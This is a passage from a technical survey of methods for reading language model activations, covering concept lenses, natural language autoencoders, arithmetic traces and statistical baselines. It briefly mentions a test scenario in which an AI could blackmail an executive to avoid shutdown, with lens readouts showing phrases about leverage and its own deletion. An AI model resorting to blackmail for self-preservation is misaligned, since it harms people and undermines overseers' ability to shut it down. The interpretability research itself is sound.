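The Template Lens has templates for about 12,700 common words. On 126 multi-step prompts whose intermediate concepts ranged from one to four tokens, the J-lens did well on single-token concepts and got sharply worse as the concepts grew longer, while the Template Lens stayed roughly constant. The same pattern appeared in 112 tests that swapped one concept for another. For example, a model asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* answered "Russian". Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vector for "tch" with the one for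 "beeth" did not. On single-token concepts, the two lenses were about equally good.

The Template Lens is less reliable in other ways. When the model's next word was on the list, the final-layer readout ranked it in the top ten only 67% of the time. A few words also ranked high on many transcripts where they made no sense, so Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the list.

The main restriction is the size of the list. Each entry takes a few hundred forward passes, so building templates for every four-word phrase is impractical, but a short list may be enough for a narrow question. The model card *Template lens* (2026) describes a 12-word pilot on Qwen3.6-27B that replicated the result on word length, followed by a 175-word panel for deception. The *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* card also offers a Template Lens for that model. The method should also work for a number such as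 42, given passages that lead up to it, but Gurnee and colleagues tested it on words.

### Proposing phrases, then scoring them

Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens builds a new list of candidate phrases for every prompt. It takes up to 20 tokens from each of three ranges of ranks within the top 100 of a J-lens or R-lens ranking, and uses each token as the start of a phrase. The model under study is given the original prompt again, with a line stating that a model reading it will think of a concept that begins with, say, "black". The model then completes the phrase, up to four tokens in all. The method keeps at most 25 candidates per layer.

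Next, each candidate needs a direction. The method puts the phrase $C$ into a fixed text that tells the model to remember a concept and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris." The model's activations over that last sentence still carry traces of the phrase, and since the sentence never changes, only the phrase can make them differ from one candidate to the next. The direction is a weighted average of those differences:

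$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

Here $h_t(C)$ is the activation at position $t$ of the Paris sentence, $\mu_t$ is its average over many concepts, and the weights $\alpha_t$ come from a calibration on 300 single-token words. After carrying $v_C$ over to the layer of interest, the method scores the candidate by how closely it points the same way as the activation $h_\ell$ once both have gone through the lens:

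$$\text{score}(C) \propto \cos\big(\text{norm}(J_\ell v_C),\ \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Phrases and single tokens appear in one ranking. To check the directions for phrases, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that each have their own token and split each word into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". The direction derived from the pieces was closest to the original word's J-lens vector in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for simpler ways of combining the pieces.

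The main test used 2,400 prompts with unnamed intermediate concepts of two to four tokens. A reading counted as a success if the concept reached the top ten at any layer in a wide middle range. In the swaps, the researchers removed the concept's direction and added that of a partner concept with a different answer. A swap counted as clean if the partner's answer entered the model's top ten and the original answer dropped out.

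| Model | Found, with J-lens | Found, with R-lens | Found, Template Lens | Clean swaps, with J-lens | Clean swaps, Template Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 22.2% | 44.2% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 21.9% | 15.7% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 23.5% | 59.0% | 9.8% |

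The Template Lens could find few of the target concepts because most were missing from its list. Gong and colleagues gave it 38,400 entries, three times the original number, but these still covered only 25.7% of the targets. When they added the right concept to every method's list, the Template Lens ranked it in the top ten for 68 to 81% of prompts, compared with 80 to 99% for the J-lens version of Concept Lens. Concept Lens therefore scores phrases somewhat better, but most of its lead comes from having the right phrase available.

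The swap results are harder to reconcile with those of Gurnee and colleagues, whose templates worked about as well as J-lens vectors. Gong and colleagues built their own templates, used other models and changed the activations differently, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Random directions produced clean swaps in at most 1.6% of trials, so the Concept Lens directions do have a specific effect.

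In Concept Lens, the model that proposes concepts also reads the prompt, so a capable model can work out "black hole" from the description without using the activation. When Gong and colleagues removed the lens clue, the right concept still appeared among the candidates for 43 to 71% of prompts. For Qwen3.6-27B, removing the clue helped. Only a phrase's score, therefore, can provide evidence about the activation, since its presence on the list provides none.

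The score depends on the activation. The researchers kept the candidates and their directions fixed and replaced the activation with one from the partner prompt. The share of concepts that ranked among the top ten candidates fell from 61–88% to 1–11%, depending on the model. A score that reflected only how well a phrase suited the prompt would not have changed.

The method is less precise about the rest of a phrase. On 37 pairs of concepts that share a first token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee", it picked the right concept for both prompts in 19 to 26 pairs, compared with about nine expected from guessing. For some models, the results also depend heavily on the prompts' wording. When the researchers rephrased the prompts as questions asking for only the answer, the success rate was 56% for Gemma-3-12B but 0.3% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B may not form the intermediate concept at all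 under those prompts, in which case there is nothing for the lens to detect.

### Letting a model describe the activation

An older approach has a model describe an activation in text it generates, without a list or scoring. Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced one such method, Patchscopes, in 2024, and Chen and colleagues published a similar one, SelfIE, the same year. Researchers first run the model on the original prompt and save the activation of interest. They then run a model on a second prompt, such as "Describe the following: x", and replace the activation at "x" with the saved one. The model continues the text as if "x" meant whatever the saved activation represents.

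This method takes almost no preparation and can return text of any length. But the model describing an activation can add things that the activation doesn't contain. In *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), Gong and colleagues report that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted activation. Patchscopes also doesn't provide a direction for the concept it names, so a causal test needs one from another source.

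Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) train the describing model and add a second model that checks it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt, as in Patchscopes, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

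$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

$\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ is the average one. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1.

Training has two stages, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation. In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor rebuild it more accurately. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new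 descriptions. The finished NLAs, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, score between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments without the first stage, some runs began producing garbled text while the score went up. To check for a hidden code in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relies on what the words mean.

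A high score still doesn't show that a description captures the model's own conclusions. An activation depends on the text before it, so a good summary of that text would also help to rebuild the activation, and NLA descriptions sometimes quote the context verbatim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested in five settings whether descriptions revealed facts known in advance. Results improved with training in all three models, though some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A language model with access to the full text would probably do well in all five settings, so these tests are better for comparing NLAs with each other than for showing what they add to reading the prompt.

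*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty for activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about an activation. If the oracle can recover the prompt from the activation, it can answer from the prompt.

NLAs do support interventions. One edits the description, has the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into activations, and adds the difference to the model's activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description and changed the carrots and rhyme words to match. The model then most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

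The edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so it might merely have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, though the edit contained no number. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

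### Phrases that have to add up to the activation

The Oracle Lens, also from Gurnee and colleagues' appendix, resembles an NLA but restricts what the reconstructor can do. The reconstructor first learns to turn phrases into template directions, using the method from the Template Lens, and then stays frozen. Breaking activations down into sums of such directions yields example phrases, from which a second model, the oracle, learns to propose phrases for an activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the oracle for lists that rebuild the activation well:

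$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i\, r(p_i), \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

The reconstructor's direction for phrase $p_i$ is $r(p_i)$, and a least-squares fit gives the amounts $a_i$. In an NLA, the reconstructor can learn to use whatever the verbalizer writes. A frozen reconstructor can't, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect this makes the Oracle Lens more faithful, though they have not measured it.

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the lists explained 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling so that all directions count equally. An NLA explains considerably more. The gap may mean that the method misses a lot, or that it recovers only what the model could readily put into words, while an NLA is meant to reproduce everything. *Oracle Lens* (2026), an open version for Qwen3.6-27B, explains about 18%.

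The rest of the evidence is a set of examples. In a test where an AI system could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the J-lens found only "black" in the sign-off of an email, while the Oracle Lens returned "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". At most positions, the Oracle Lens's phrases look like predictions of the coming text, but at punctuation and line breaks they often read as comments on the situation. At the timestamp of the email announcing the shutdown, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", whereas the model actually wrote continuations like "2 hours ago".

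The phrases have directions, so researchers could use them in interventions, but Gurnee and colleagues report no swaps with them. Gong and colleagues compared an open Oracle Lens with Concept Lens on the same activations from layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B. The Oracle Lens readings mentioned the right concept in 2.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% for Concept Lens with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens. These results are very weak evidence about which method is better, because layer 44 lies just before the range where concepts become easy to read in that model.

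### Choosing a method

The compute figures below for Concept Lens, Template Lens and Oracle Lens come from Gong and colleagues and are for Qwen3.6-27B. They exclude fitting the J-lens, and the Oracle Lens figure is extrapolated from trial runs. The NLA figure is for reinforcement learning on Gemma-3-27B, which took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

| Method | What it can return | Preparation | What restricts its words | Interventions |
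|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template Lens | Entries on a fixed list | 20–30 A100-hours and $1,500–2,000 | The list | Swaps, with conflicting results |
| Concept Lens | Phrases of up to four tokens | At most 0.1 A100-hours | A score against the activation | 16–59% clean swaps |
| Oracle Lens | A short list of free phrases | 2,000–4,000 A100-hours for one layer | Phrases must sum to the activation | Possible, but untested |
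| Patchscopes | Free text | Almost none | Nothing | Needs a separate direction |
| NLA | Free text of up to about 500 tokens | About 580 H100-hours for one layer, plus the first stage | A trained model must rebuild the activation | Edited descriptions, about half succeed |

A researcher who already has a few candidates in mind for the intermediate should probably build a small Template Lens. If the intermediate is an unknown phrase and a J-lens or R-lens is available, Concept Lens takes the least compute of the methods that have a real check on their output. It reads 52 layers in about four seconds, and the R-lens version found more than the J-lens version in all five models.

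NLAs are most useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them this way to audit models before release. The group has released trained NLAs for several open models, so users of those models can avoid the largest expense, which is training. Reading is still slow because each activation takes hundreds of tokens to describe, and they consider it impractical to cover a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Each of their NLAs also reads only one layer, so following a phrase from the layer where it first appears requires a Template Lens or Concept Lens.

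## Taking a reading: following an intermediate value through layers and positions

Arithmetic is good for learning to read a lens because anyone can work out the intermediate values beforehand. One prompt in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly continues with 49. If the model takes the steps in the usual order, it gets 21, then 42, then 49.

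### The trace from 21 to 49

Gurnee and colleagues plotted the J-lens rank of all three numbers at the final token. None ranks well in the first third of the network. They then climb together until about layer 71 (on the scale from 0 to 100), where 21 reaches first place. The number 42 gets there about eight points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The paper samples 25 evenly spaced layers, about four points apart, so these timings are coarse and the eight-point gap is only two samples.

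The joint climb before layer 71 is easy to overinterpret. The model might already roughly represent all three values, or number tokens in general might be rising because the prompt is about arithmetic. Plotting a few numbers that play no part in the calculation, such as 38 and 57, would help distinguish these explanations.

A separate experiment checked the timing without using the lens. The researchers averaged the model's activations over many prompts in which the first sum was some other number, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer. Around layer 71, this changed the answer to the one the other number implies. At earlier or later layers it had no effect. The same intervention on 42 worked around layer 79, and on 49 only in the last few layers. This agreement is good evidence that the lens shows the correct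 order and depth, at least for this prompt. Nanda's replication on an open model did not reproduce the J-lens's advantage on arithmetic.

### Choosing a position and the tokens to count

The final token is the natural place to start, since the model computes its answer there and any information the answer depends on must eventually reach it. But the model may compute the intermediate value, 21, at an earlier token, such as the closing bracket, and later move it to the final token.

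Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so a position can't hold the result of a calculation whose numbers come later. At the opening bracket, the model has processed neither 4 nor 17. If 21 ranked highly there, something other than the sum would have to explain it. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the ranks at every layer and position, and each value appeared only once its operands were available. The cells where a value can't yet have been computed provide a built-in check on any trace, and they are worth examining before the others.

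One also has to decide which tokens count as 21. The model may represent the number as digits, with or without a leading space, or as a word. When the researchers traced the same calculation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, "twent", "26" and "29" appeared alongside "21". "Twent" fits every number from 20 to 29, so it is weak evidence for 21, and "26" and "29" are different numbers. These tokens may show a value that is still forming, but accepting them after seeing the readout could make almost any calculation look successful. One should therefore choose the accepted tokens before seeing the readout.

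### Finding the layers a lens can read

For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues put the usable layers at roughly 38 to 92. They first compared the J-lens vectors at different layers using centered kernel alignment. This measure compares how similar the vectors for each pair of tokens are at one layer with how similar they are at another, and it works even if the layers use different coordinates. The layers fell into three blocks: about the first third of the network, a long middle stretch and a few layers at the end. The borders are probably less sharp than they look, because the paper samples only some layers, and in some models the change is more gradual.

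Four other measurements change at about the same depths:

| Measurement | Early layers | Middle layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the token scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence of the top token across nearby positions | Near the level for shuffled positions | High | Falls back towards that level |
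| Share of dimensions over which the J-lens vectors spread | Small | Most of them | Rises again |

Excess kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. For token scores $z$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, it is

$$\kappa = \text{average}\left[\left(\frac{z-m}{s}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

The bell curve scores 0. A readout in which a few tokens stand far above the rest scores much higher, so a value near 0 means that no tokens stand out. Persistence helps distinguish a topic or task, which should stay near the top for several tokens, from a guess about the next word, which changes at every position.

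All the lenses converge on the model's next token in the last few layers, so seeing 49 there is the least interesting part of the trace.

The lack of clear readings in the early layers is harder to interpret, because all of these measurements depend on the J-lens. The early layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail there. At these depths, its matrix has to summarize nearly the whole network, and its vectors occupy a small part of the available space, so it can't separate tokens well. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

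They did find a change near layer 38 that doesn't depend on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's starting vector with a blend of two countries' vectors, in varying proportions. At each layer, they measured where the activation lay along the line between the activations for the two unblended countries. In early layers, this position shifted smoothly as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The experiment covered 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

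The model's representations do change around layer 38, but the J-lens can still produce readable output at earlier layers. When the country was unambiguous, its name began to appear after only a few layers, though it could have been carried over from the input.

The band from Sonnet 4.5 is a reasonable first guess for a different model, but that model's band still has to be measured. Choosing the layers where 21 appears, and then reporting that 21 appears in them, would be circular. Ordinary text unrelated to the calculation is enough to find the band.

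### Rank, probability and cosine

Rank is the easiest measure to interpret and to compare between layers, but it doesn't show whether the top token leads by a wide margin or hardly at all. It also depends on the other tokens, so 21 can fall in rank if the scores for 20 and 22 rise while its own stays the same.

Probabilities show the margin, but fitting a J-lens does not ensure that its probabilities are accurate at a middle layer. A value of 0.02 there may be a strong signal. Comparing a word with control words in the same readout is safer. For example, Gurnee and colleagues measured whether a model represented its situation as a test by averaging the log probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracting the average for a hundred unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar".

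The third option is the cosine similarity between the activation $h$ and the token's J-lens vector $v$:

$$\cos(h,v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so a token can't score highly just because its vector is long. It suits questions about a single word, such as whether "spider" is present above some threshold, because it doesn't require ranking the whole vocabulary. In a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of around $1/\sqrt{5120}$, or 0.014, so even a cosine as small as 0.1 would be far above chance. But real activations share some common directions, so the typical cosine for unrelated words may not be zero and should be measured.

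### From a ranked list to a sparse decomposition

Each token in a ranked list is scored separately, so tokens with similar vectors tend to get similar scores. Suppose the vector for "21" is (1, 0), the vector for "twenty" is (0.8, 0.6) and the activation is (2, 0). The tokens score 2 and 1.6, so both rank highly, even though the activation is just twice the vector for "21".

A sparse decomposition avoids this double counting by rebuilding the activation as a short sum of J-lens vectors:

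$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

Gurnee and colleagues use an algorithm called gradient pursuit, which adds one vector at a time. At each step it picks the vector that best matches what is missing from the sum, then readjusts the amounts $a_i$. In the example it would pick "21" with an amount of 2, which leaves nothing over, so the amount for "twenty" is 0.

The J-space is the set of activations that one can write as such a sum, usually with $K$ no larger than 25. Despite its name, it isn't a linear subspace. Adding two members can produce an activation that requires up to 50 vectors, and the J-lens vectors usually span the entire residual stream.

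To count the active vectors, the researchers kept adding vectors until the next one improved the fit no more than it would with an equally large set of random directions. They call the resulting number the occupancy. It is close to zero in the first third of Sonnet 4.5 and around 25 in the usable band, though it varies between contexts. After subtracting what random directions explain, the vectors account for at most 10% of the activation's variance, so a reading covers only a small part of the residual stream's contents.

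Twenty-five active vectors do not necessarily represent 25 separate ideas. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, its readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which ones ranked in the top 25 at each comma. With unrelated words, about six of those read so far appeared across all layers in the band, but only one or two at a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. "Whale" in a readout may therefore be one of many words that together represent sea animals, rather than a sign that the model is representing a whale specifically.

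Gurnee and colleagues decomposed Sonnet 4.5's activations on the arithmetic prompt at every layer and position, which showed more about how the model calculates than ranks alone could. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each selected token influenced the selected tokens in the next layer. Both 21 and the token "doubled" fed into 42. The model seems to have combined "multiply" and "2" into a single operation. When the researchers replaced "doubled" with "tripled" inside the model, its answer became 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

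In another test, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 much more likely, since 63 + 7 is 70. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 much more likely, since 63 × 2 + 7 is 133. Merely pushing a favoured number towards the output would not explain these two different answers.

The first addition left hardly any trace. The number 21 appeared already computed, with some input from "seventeen" and none from 4, and replacing 4 or 17 with other numbers had essentially no effect on the answer. The model must use both numbers to get 21, so it apparently adds them in a form the J-lens can't read. More generally, most of the influence on the output passed through the part of the activations left unexplained.

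There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so many different decompositions fit about equally well, and gradient pursuit settles on one by making the best choice at each step. It can select a near miss such as 26 at one layer and not select the correct value, 21, until a few layers later. Rank is simpler and good enough for following a value that one can name in advance, while decomposition is more useful for listing what is active.

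### Baselines for a reading

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations still correlate with whether the review is positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations. The paper also trains a probe on the random activations, and the probe predicts sentiment better than one might expect with an untrained network. This is probably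 because random weights still preserve a good deal of information about which words are in the input, and words like "awful" indicate the sentiment. The probe can therefore decode sentiment that the network hasn't computed.

An untrained network is therefore also a useful baseline for a lens. A researcher can fit a lens to a copy of the model with random weights and run the same search for 21. The copy can't add, so a high rank for 21 must come from the lens, the tokens or the search. This is a weak test, as the position paper says. Partly trained checkpoints are a more demanding comparison, because they have learned what arithmetic prompts look like, perhaps before learning to solve them.

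Changing the prompt is easier and, for a trace like this one, tells us more. If 17 becomes 18, the expected values become 22, 44 and 51, and the trace should change to match. We can also keep the numbers but remove the calculation, for instance by presenting 4, 17, 2 and 7 as a list to copy. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar baseline for silent tasks, in which a model is told to think about something while copying or reading an unrelated text. Without that instruction, the target word ranked first in the readout in almost no trials.

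Some tokens rank highly regardless of position, and shuffling the positions helps identify them. If "21" is as common at randomly chosen positions as at the ones where the calculation would require it, finding it at those positions is only weak evidence that the model is using it in the calculation.

Random directions test whether the lens's own vectors matter. One version rotates the activation at random before applying the lens, which keeps its length but breaks its relation to the tokens. With $B$ random rotations, a standard estimate of the chance of a result this good is

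$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of rotations that do at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that twenty rotations are enough to reach $p = 1/21$, just under 0.05. Each rotation takes at most one forward pass. But a rotated activation is a very artificial baseline. The lens will rarely decode it to a number, so outperforming this baseline doesn't show that the lens can distinguish 21 from 22.

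### How often a word turns up by chance

Even with random readouts, a long enough search will find the word one is looking for. Suppose a lens puts a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in random order at every layer and position. A chosen word lands in the top 10 of any one cell with probability 10/50,000, or 0.0002. If the arithmetic prompt has 12 tokens and we search the 14 sampled layers from 38 to 92, there are 168 cells. The chance of at least one hit is

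$$1 - (1 - 0.0002)^{168} \approx 0.033$$

The chance grows quickly as the search gets wider:

| Search over 14 layers | Comparisons | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| One word at the final token | 14 | 0.3% |
| One word at all 12 tokens | 168 | 3.3% |
| Any of 20 fitting words at all 12 tokens | 3,360 | 49% |
| One word in a transcript of 1,000 tokens | 14,000 | 94% |

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but in a real model they are not. Neighbouring layers share most of their vector, so a word that appears at one layer tends to appear at the next. Because hits cluster in this way, the chance of finding at least one is lower than the table gives.

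The assumption that every token is equally likely causes a much bigger error in the opposite direction. If the activations encode only that a two-digit number is coming, and the lens's top 10 in each cell is a random choice from the 90 such numbers, then 21 has a one in nine chance of appearing in each cell. Over 14 layers at the final token alone, it would have about an 81% chance of reaching the top 10 at least once.

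Reaching first place is stronger evidence, since it has a probability of about 15% under the same assumptions. The order strengthens the evidence much more, because the probability that 21 and 42 both reach first place, with 21 getting there earlier, is about 1%. The 49 adds no evidence, since any lens would eventually show it.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. It doesn't require the comparisons to be independent, but it can be very strict with thousands of overlapping cells. An alternative is to compare 21 with control words. One finds the best rank that 21 reaches anywhere in the grid, does the same for every two-digit number that plays no part in the calculation, and counts how many of them rank at least as well. Because the search covers the same cells for every number, the comparison already accounts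 for how many cells there are and for any dependence between them. It still assumes that, without the calculation, 21 would be no more likely to appear than the others.

Researchers can still browse readouts for ideas, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands. Any pattern found this way then needs a test on new prompts, with the words, positions and layers fixed beforehand.

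### Known values in models that reason without words

A single arithmetic prompt can't show how reliable such traces are. For that, one needs many problems whose intermediate values are all known. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small transformer with three layers on problems of this kind. The model starts with a number $s_1 = x_1$ and repeatedly computes

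$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

The final "mod 50" means taking the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 7, 9 and 3, the intermediate value is 14 and the answer is 43. During training, the model learns both to write out the steps and to replace them with six vectors, called latent thoughts. It computes these vectors before answering, and people can't read them as text.

On two-step problems, the logit lens could read the intermediate value from all six latent thoughts. The value's probability, averaged over layers and test problems, ranged from 0.359 to 0.709 depending on the latent thought, far above the 0.02 expected from a random guess among 50 numbers.

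But the model doesn't use the value everywhere it is readable. Liang and Pan changed the second input, which made the intermediate value wrong, and then restored the original activation at one place. Restoring it just before the latent thoughts brought accuracy back to 100%. Recovery was around 80% at the first latent thought, around 70% in the earlier layers of the second, and zero at later ones. A position where restoration failed could still matter, because the answer could also be drawing on wrong values elsewhere. So they also let the answer attend to only one of these places at a time. Each of the first four latent thoughts could supply most of the needed information, but the last two could not. A reading from the sixth would be correct, but it wouldn't show where the answer gets its information.

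On longer problems, with four or more steps, however, the lens found only the last one or two intermediate values. The separately trained probes also missed the earlier values, which suggests that the lens wasn't at fault. Liang and Pan's explanation is that the model often doesn't need those values. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information in the earlier values no longer matters. If the divisor, or modulus, is prime, multiplying by anything except zero keeps all the possibilities distinct, so the model can't discard any information. With prime moduli, accuracy dropped and the readable intermediate values largely disappeared. An incomplete trace may therefore accurately reflect a model that has found a shortcut or one that has failed to learn the steps.

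### Values that stay in place and values that move

Looped transformers, which run the same few layers repeatedly, show most clearly how much the choice of position matters. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) compared two designs on chains of relations, where each step leads from one entity to the next. An example in ordinary language would be the birthplace of the mother of someone's employer. They trained both models only on final answers, with inputs of up to 12 tokens.

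One design feeds the input in again on every loop and reads the answer from a marker at the end. At this marker, the logit lens ranked the correct intermediate entity first 100% of the time on every loop, even for inputs of 15 tokens, which were longer than any in training. Its accuracy was low at the positions of the relations.

The other design receives the input only once, and its readable values move across positions from loop to loop. Each entity becomes readable at the position of the relation that produces it, and the furthest readable position advances by one or two with each loop. For 15-token inputs, the probability of the correct entity peaked at about 0.95 to 1.00 within the training range and at 0.90 to 0.92 beyond it. These figures are somewhat high because they use the best loop for each position, but a lucky peak could hardly account for values this high. A researcher who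 looked only at the end of the input would see little of the chain until the loop in which the readable position reached it.

Liang and colleagues tested whether the model uses the values that the lens reads. In the second design, they replaced the activation at the fifth relation with the one from a problem that had the same relations but a different starting entity. The entity at the next position changed to the one implied by the transplanted activation in 90.6% of cases, and the final answer did too in 73.4%.

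In the first design, they found that an activation also carries a sign of whether the model has already used a relation, which a list of entities would leave out. When they replaced a relation's activation with the one from two loops later, the model skipped that relation, and accuracy on the step fell to 9.4%. Adding back the average difference between unused and used relations restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%. The text of the problem was the same throughout. A lens may therefore identify the right item without showing whether the model will still use it.

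Both designs could also reach correct answers by exploiting regularities in the task, without representing every intermediate entity. A value may therefore be missing from an otherwise good trace because it was never represented, rather than because the lens failed to detect it.

### A correct count and a wrong answer

In these small models, readable values mostly accompanied correct answers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary language models on a task they fail, counting how often a letter occurs in a word. Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters were tested on 10,000 prompts, such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3. Most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing, and some nearly always answered "1".

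Probes could nevertheless recover the correct count from the last token of the word, with more than 80% accuracy at most layers. They could do so even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information does not reach that position.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 wrongly answered prompts to track the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. The gap widened sharply at the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention added 9, and its MLP added 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. The researchers conclude that the models compute the right count and that late layers suppress it.

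The probe accuracies overstate the evidence for the first half of this conclusion. A probe trained to count the letter "p" may learn to add up the spelling information in the model's activations for each piece of a word, even though the model itself might never do this addition. The researchers used different words for training and testing, but different words can share pieces. Training the same probe on an untrained copy of each model would show how accurate it can be from the pieces alone.

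The choice of prompts guarantees part of the suppression result. When the model answers a prompt wrongly, its answer must end up more probable than the correct one. In the middle layers, the logit lens may give all numbers so little probability that the gap between the two answers is close to zero whatever the model represents. The gap would then open at the end with or without suppression. An intervention in Qwen2.5-3B gives some independent support for suppression. When the researchers copied the activity of one attention head in the last layer from a prompt with the desired answer, the model favoured that answer less, by 10 to 15% on their scale. Repeating the lens measurement on correctly answered prompts, with differences in logits instead of probabilities, would show how much of the late change is specific to the errors.

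## Reading task instructions and items held in mind

Task instructions can show up in a lens readout in different forms. If a model is told to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence, the lens might return "imagine", which names the operation, or "orange", an item the model could be holding in mind because of the instruction. If the prompt leaves a decision to the model, the lens might return the strategy the model chose, such as "repeat".

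### Instructions inferred from examples

Language models can pick up a task from examples alone, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model continues with "Yellow", though the prompt contains no instruction to name a colour. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested whether the model condenses such examples into a single vector that represents the task.

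The researchers ran a model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. Then they gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the saved one. The new prompt contained no examples, so the model had to get the task from the saved activation. It had to get the query from the new prompt, because "Corn" did not appear in the first run.

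Across 18 tasks, inserting the vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples in view, while runs without the vector reached only 10–20%. When the vector conflicted with examples in the prompt, the model usually followed the vector. For instance, when the prompt's examples called for the last item of a list and the vector came from examples calling for the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

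*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if inserting it raises the model's performance above its level without examples and close to its level with them. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples, but says the underlying mechanism is poorly understood.

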